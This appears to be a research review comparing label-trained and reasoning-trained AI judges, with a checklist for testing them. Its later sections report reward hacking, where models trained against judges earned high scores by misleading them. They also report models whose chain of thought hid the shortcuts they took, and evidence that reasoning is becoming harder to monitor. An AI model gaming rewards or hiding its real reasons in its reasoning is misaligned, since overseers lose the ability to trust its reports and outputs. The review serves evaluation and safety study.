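In the best result, a model that wrote out its reasons agreed with trained readers on about four in five pairs of creative texts. This still counts against a strict version of premise 3. It would count against premise 4 only if the model beat a label-only version of itself trained on the same verdicts.

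### Reasons written by a teacher who knows the answer

Labels and written reasoning can also work together. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study decisions that AI agents make during long tasks, such as repairing a large program. An agent may have to choose between two approaches long before a test shows which one works. The team found such choices in recorded runs, hid everything that happened afterwards and used the outcome to label the better option. More reasoning effort did not help GPT-5.6 Sol make these choices, as it scored 56.2% at low effort and 56.0% at the maximum.

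They then trained Qwen3.6-27B on 390 forks from software projects. They split the forks into halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half in two stages, and tested it on the other half.

1. **Learn from reasons.** A copy of the same model acted as the teacher. Its prompt named the better option, and it wrote reasoning that led to that option. The student saw only the question and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, a technique called distillation.
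2. **Learn from labels.** The student wrote its own reasoning about the training forks. The ordinary label loss then adjusted only its final choice.

On unseen tasks, the share of forks the model got right in both orders rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When Pan and colleagues combined the probabilities from the two orders into one choice, the model was right on 53% of forks before training and 74% afterwards.

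This success is surprising, because a teacher who knows the verdict can argue for either option. The forks probably avoid much of this problem because they often contain decisive evidence, which is rare in a 150-word pitch. For 314 of the 390 forks, a language model judged that the record before the fork was enough to justify the better option. For example, an earlier error message might rule out one approach. The teacher can point to that message, and the student can learn to look for similar ones.

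Pan and colleagues say that a model trained only on the labels would memorise them, but they do not report testing one. Their student model memorised a good deal. Judging each order separately, it was right 92.9% of the time on forks it had trained on and 62.4% on new ones. The experiment shows that training on labels and reasons together works, but not how much the reasons added.

### Labels first, then reasoning

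In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to read a radiologist's written report on a chest X-ray and list which of 13 findings it mentions. They first trained the models on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled without giving reasons. They then used GRPO to train the models further on the same reports, with a reward for a correct list and for including some reasoning in the right format.

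The GRPO stage raised F1 in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. Radiologists labelled these test sets, which came from three collections and had only 50 or 100 reports each. The results were mixed on a larger set of 1,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o.

| Model | F1 after labels | F1 after labels, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.640 | 0.707 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.608 | 0.658 |
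| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.809 | 0.804 |

Llama had learned the most from the labels and gained nothing further on this set. Qwen improved because it caught 65% of the findings, up from 54%, while the share of its answers that were right stayed at about 78%. The GRPO versions also had an extra stage of training, which could explain part of the improvement.

Training on labels first makes sense because labels can teach a model even when it is rarely right. Once the model succeeds fairly often, GRPO has both successes and failures to learn from.

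After the initial training on labels, however, Llama's output merely repeated its list of findings instead of explaining them, and GRPO only partly restored the explanations. Wei and colleagues also replaced GRPO with fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning for 200 reports, which gave better explanations but generally less accurate lists.

The task requires little tacit judgment. If a report mentions a breathing tube, the right answer includes "support devices", and the model can quote the relevant phrase as evidence.

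### What separates these tasks from those where labels won

GRPO produced very different results on two tasks with versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Konan, Liu and Liu trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict conference decisions, and it did barely better than guessing. Tong and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version, and its accuracy on citations rose from 50.2% to 76.6%. Both studies used eight attempts per case and a reward based mainly on whether the answer was right. Several differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

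**Comparison or absolute grading.** A model that judges papers one at a time can accept nearly all of them, as this one did, but a model comparing two papers has to reject one. Comparison alone doesn't make training on reasoning work better, because training on labels also worked better when models compared research ideas. Nor is comparison necessary, since training on reasoning helped with single radiology reports.

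Before training, the model scored about 50% on citations, where guessing would give 25%. On conference decisions it did almost exactly as well as guessing, so the reward had little good reasoning to strengthen.

Tong and colleagues had about 30 times as many cases, and their judges kept getting more accurate with more training cases. But other studies found gains with 2,000 radiology reports and with fewer than 400 software forks. A large dataset probably matters most when individual labels are noisy.

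Training on reasoning has the clearest advantage when a judge can name what to look for and check whether it is there. J1's separate results for correctness and preference are the best sign of this.

| Task | Can a judge name the criteria? | Is there evidence to check? | Did reasoning beat labels alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in radiology reports | Yes | Yes | Usually, when added after labels |
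| Scores for chatbot answers | Largely | Often | Yes, with a reward that gave partial credit |
| School essays | Largely | Some | Slightly, with a reward that gave partial credit |
| Decisions in software projects | Often | Usually | No label-only version reported |
| Citations | In part | Little | No label-only version reported |
| Creative writing | In part | Little | Not tested on matched data |
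| Conference decisions | In part | Some | No |
| Which research idea works better | In part | Little | No on the main test, unclear in new fields |

In the experiments with a reasonably fair comparison, training on reasoning did better on tasks whose criteria people can largely state. The two results on judgments most like taste, for citations and creative writing, have no matched model trained only on labels. They show that training on reasoning can work for such judgments, but not that it works better than training on labels.

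The journal-tier task combines several conditions that are bad for reasoning RL. The model grades one pitch at a time, starts with accuracy close to chance, and has no findings to check. Training on labels could therefore do better on this task even if tacit knowledge played no part in the result.

Training a label-only judge on the citation pairs would be a more informative test, because reasoning RL is already known to work on them. The 4-billion-parameter judge, OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, and the benchmark are both public, so another team could compare a label-only version directly with the released judge.

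## Whether a label-trained judge can be relied on

A label-only judge that won that comparison might still be unreliable. Researchers usually measure accuracy on held-out cases, which are kept out of training but come from the same collection. High accuracy on these shows that the judge can predict more verdicts of the same kind. We still wouldn't know how it will do on unfamiliar cases, what happens when another model is trained to get favourable verdicts from it, or whether anyone can find out why it reached a verdict. The test also wouldn't reveal a bias in the labels, because the test labels have the same bias.

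### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the well-known slogan that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorise while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with each method on two tasks, then changed the rules of the tasks.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had one version in text alone and one with images.

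| Accuracy under the new rules | Starting point | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Street directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Street directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The supervised models' losses are more striking than the gains from reinforcement learning, which were only about three points in the card game. The two methods differed in more than the reward. During reinforcement learning, a checking program commented on each attempt and the model could then revise its answer. Chu and colleagues found that more rounds of checking improved generalisation. They also had to begin with some supervised fine-tuning, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

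The supervised models were trained without long chains of thought, so they resemble a judge of research pitches trained only on labels. If the slogan applied to judgment, such a judge would probably fail on any pitch that differed much from the ones it was trained on.

### Prompts, training time and data

Several teams have since traced much of the gap to choices that researchers can change without giving up supervised fine-tuning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model to answer with only the next move. It solved 98% of puzzles when the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right", but none when the prompt renamed the moves so that 1 meant up and 2 meant down.

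The model could still play, however. In another test, the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It was ignoring the instructions, which had been identical in every training example and so had never affected the right answer. Lin and colleagues then trained a new version, giving the moves random names in each training example. This version still wrote only a move, but it solved 84% to 92% of the renamed puzzles.

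Varying the names did not help with harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the answer-only model solved 19% when trained with fixed names and 9% when trained with varied ones. A model that imitated written reasoning under varied prompts solved 40%, and one trained with reinforcement learning solved 10%. But imitation succeeded partly because of reinforcement learning, since Lin and colleagues took the reasoning texts from a model they had already trained that way on the same puzzles.

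Short training can also make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell early in training, then recovered and passed their starting level. On graduate-level science questions, the model began at 44.1% and reached 63.3% after eight passes through the data. With the number of updates fixed, repetition mattered more than variety. Eight passes through 2,500 examples led to 59.9%, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000.

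The amount of data is rarely equal either. In reinforcement learning a model might make eight attempts at each problem, while a supervised model usually sees one correct solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised model on as many solutions as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 138,000, including some 98,000 with wrong final answers. Both models were trained only on mathematics problems, and the supervised model did about as well as the reinforcement learning model on reasoning tests in other subjects. It did better still when 10% of the solutions came from a larger model. The other 90% came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised training again built on earlier reinforcement learning.

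In the study of models that reason about images, Yu and colleagues found that the better training method depends on the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning beat GRPO by about two points on average in the weaker models, but GRPO led by 0.6 points in the strongest.

Except for the answer-only models in the Sokoban study, all the supervised models in these replies learned to imitate written reasoning. The replies are therefore stronger evidence for supervised fine-tuning as a method than for training on labels alone.

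### From puzzles to judgment

In Sokoban and the card game, a written rule settles every case and any change to it appears in the prompt, so a model that works through the steps has all the information it needs. A judge of research pitches never receives the rule. If economists lose interest in a method next year, the pitches will contain no sign of the change, and a judge that reasons at length will have no more access to it than one that answers directly. The advantage of written reasoning on harder puzzles may therefore not carry over to taste. Lin and colleagues say that their results need testing on open-ended and creative tasks.

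The evidence that bears most directly on judgment comes from Mule and colleagues, who tested their models on research ideas from other fields. The label-only model and the main reasoning version both scored more than 20 points lower on these ideas than on the original test, so neither method taught the model to recognise good ideas equally well across fields.

The finding about fixed prompts probably applies to a judge of pitches too. A judge trained on thousands of pitches under one set of instructions can learn to match the labels without using those instructions. An editor who later asks it to give more weight to methods than to novelty may get the same verdicts as before.

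### When another model trains against the judge

Developers often use a judge's scores as rewards for training a second model, such as one that writes stories or proposes research. This is a severe test of the judge, because the second model will learn to exploit any weakness that earns it higher scores. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without an improvement in what it is supposed to measure.

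In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared judges with and without reasoning in this role. In a three-stage experiment, they used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the standard of good judgment.

1. The large model scored answers to users' requests from 0 to 9, giving about 164,000 training examples.
2. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some learned to output only the score, which is label-only fine-tuning. Others first imitated the large model's reasoning and scores, and then went through GRPO.
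3. The team used each small judge to reward three other models for their answers to new requests. The large model then scored those answers on about 1,000 held-out requests.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the large model's scores before the third stage, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Small judge | Agreement | Large model's scores for answers trained against this judge |
|---|---|---|
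| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, imitated reasoning, then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, GRPO without imitated reasoning | 86.0 | Did not reach a high level |

The score-only judges led to severe reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models trained against them eventually earned the maximum score from their judge, while the large model rated their answers lower and lower. A larger judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Accuracy on held-out cases did not predict this, since the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge had agreed with the large model more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did.

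Liu and colleagues read the answers of one model trained with the reasoning judges and found that it earned its high scores by misleading judges instead of helping users. The reasoning judges had copied the large model's preferences closely enough to copy its weaknesses too. The trained model's answers also scored well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which, like the large model, comes from OpenAI.

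This result is bad for label-only judges, but it does not favour reasoning RL. Judges that learned to reason through reward alone led to reward hacking much as the score-only judges did. The judges that did better had imitated the reasoning of the large model they were trained to copy, and no one can supply such reasoning for a human editor whose judgment is tacit. The large model's scores also came from written rules and long reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about labels that record human taste.

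Reward can rise without the model improving, even when it comes from an answer key. Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO on problems with images and found that reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell.

### Do written reasons explain a verdict?

A label-only judge gives a tier and a set of probabilities, but no explanation of why it rated an author's pitch "limited". Someone could prompt the model for reasons afterwards, but those reasons could not have produced the verdict. A judge that reasons first seems better in this respect, provided that its chain of thought accurately reflects what drove the answer.

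A judge rewarded only for choosing the right tier can often do so without giving honest reasons. In the essay-scoring experiment, the scores were accurate but the feedback was poor. The clearest recent evidence concerns models that take shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned such shortcuts during reinforcement learning. When the reward included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a model took the shortcut while its chain of thought described a genuine attempt at the problem.

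Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. No released model came from the run. The figures for the run come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

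Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had worked. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

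A judge of research may take shortcuts, such as favouring long pitches or fashionable topics. Its developer may also reward explanations that readers find convincing, as the teams working on essays and content moderation did in part. Because readers would not find "This pitch is long" convincing, such a reward could teach the judge to leave out its real reasons, much as Google's penalty did, though nobody has shown this for judges of research.

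The trend is also towards models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Better base models can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects both changes to make chains of thought less useful for monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that tests before release showed a weakening of several properties that make systems easy to monitor.

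Written reasons, which a label-only judge doesn't give, are still useful when a reader can check them against the case. If a judge objects that a study has no control group, the study's author can check whether that is true. The objection is useful to her even if it isn't what led to the verdict.

### Prejudice in the labels

The study in the gaming pitch shows how a judge could learn a prejudice. Suppose hiring managers mark applicants down for listing video games, whatever their ability. A model trained on the managers' decisions will learn to do the same, and this will raise its measured accuracy on held-out decisions. Detecting the prejudice requires a measure of ability that does not come from the managers.

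In peer review, later citations can serve as an imperfect second measure. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReviewGuard* that reviewers score conservatively and that models trained to imitate them inherit their biases. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write reviews and ratings, using 16,861 machine-learning papers with reviewers' comments and average scores. They then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to reward ratings that matched later citations. The main test used the 1,000 most-cited papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published.

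| Source of rating (1 to 10) | Average for the 100 most-cited | Average for the 100 least-cited | Rank correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.32 | 5.06 | 0.49 |
| Model trained on reviews | 5.89 | 4.98 | 0.68 |
| The same model after GRPO on citations | 6.48 | 5.37 | 0.78 |

The most-cited group averaged 214 citations and the least-cited about 6, yet the reviewers rated them almost alike. (Their average ratings show no steady decline across the groups in between, which makes the correlation of 0.49 look surprisingly high.)

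The middle row does not fit the argument about inherited bias very well. A model trained on reviewers' opinions predicted citations better than the reviewers did. As with formulas that outperform the judges they copy, the likely explanation is that the model leaves out much of the individual reviewers' inconsistency. Training on citations widened the gap between the top and bottom groups only from 0.91 to 1.11 points. If reviewers share a bias against papers that later become influential, this experiment suggests it does less damage than their inconsistency.

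There are several reasons for caution. Conferences had rejected all these papers, so their ratings could vary only a little. Authors may have improved the papers before publishing them elsewhere. Citations also favour popular topics, so training on them may replace one bias with another. Rasool and colleagues treat citations as a noisy sign of attention and recommend the score only as an optional flag for editors.

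Stated criteria are a common remedy for prejudice, but they can make it harder to see. An employer could tell a judge to consider only evidence of teamwork and persistence. This would help if it stopped the judge from counting gaming as a fault. But the judge could go on marking gamers down and cite teamwork as the reason, since volleyball is obviously a team sport.

The experiments give some grounds for pessimism. The Sokoban result suggests that new criteria may have no effect on a judge fine-tuned on labels under fixed instructions. In Liu and colleagues' study, criteria written by the large model raised an untrained judge's agreement with that model from 41.7 to 60.9, and a fine-tuned judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. The labels came from the same model, so closer agreement with it would not help if it were prejudiced. Liu and colleagues did not test for prejudice, so this is only indirect evidence.

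A more direct test is to change the suspect feature and nothing else. If replacing "video gaming" with "volleyball" on the same résumé raises the score, the judge is using the hobby, whatever reasons it gives. The test works equally well on a judge that gives no reasons.

### Checks for a user

Someone who plans to use a label-trained judge can run the following checks without access to its weights, provided that it reports probabilities.

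1. *Reword and shorten the cases.* Ask a careful writer to rephrase 100 pitches without changing their content, and count how many change tier. Then cut each pitch down to its topic alone. If accuracy barely falls, the judge is probably rating topics. Konan and colleagues' controls for names, layout and length are a good model for finding other surface cues.

2. *Change the instructions.* Rename the tiers, or reverse a numerical scale so that 1 is best instead of worst. A judge that carries on as before is not reading its instructions, so adding criteria to the prompt will probably achieve little.

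3. *Test on later years.* A random split mixes old and new cases and can hide a decline. ReviewGuard's correlation with citations was about 0.79 on a random sample of its test papers, 0.71 on papers from 2023 and 0.67 on those from 2024 and 2025. Part of that fall may come from the labels, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations. It is also worth testing separately on cases that appeared after the underlying model's training data ends, since the model may have read about older ones.

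4. *Test each field separately.* An average can conceal a field where the judge does no better than guessing. A user who wants verdicts on archaeology needs labelled archaeology pitches, even if the judge does well in economics and psychology.

5. *Compare confidence with accuracy.* Take the verdicts to which the judge gave a probability of about 70%, and see how many were right. With 200 such verdicts, a well-calibrated judge should get about 140 right, and anything from 127 to 153 is within ordinary chance. Repeat this on the later years and separate fields, because a judge may stay confident where its accuracy has dropped.

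6. *Put it under pressure before using it as a reward.* Have a model write 100 pitches on one question, and let the judge pick the best five. Then ask several experts, who don't know which ones it picked, to compare those five with five chosen at random. Because experts agree so little about research, this needs many comparisons. If the judge's favourites are no better than the random ones, training a model to please it will probably make things worse. If they are better, the user should still repeat the comparison throughout training, since the answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment improved before they deteriorated. People should read some of the answers themselves, because a second model can be misled in the same way as the first.
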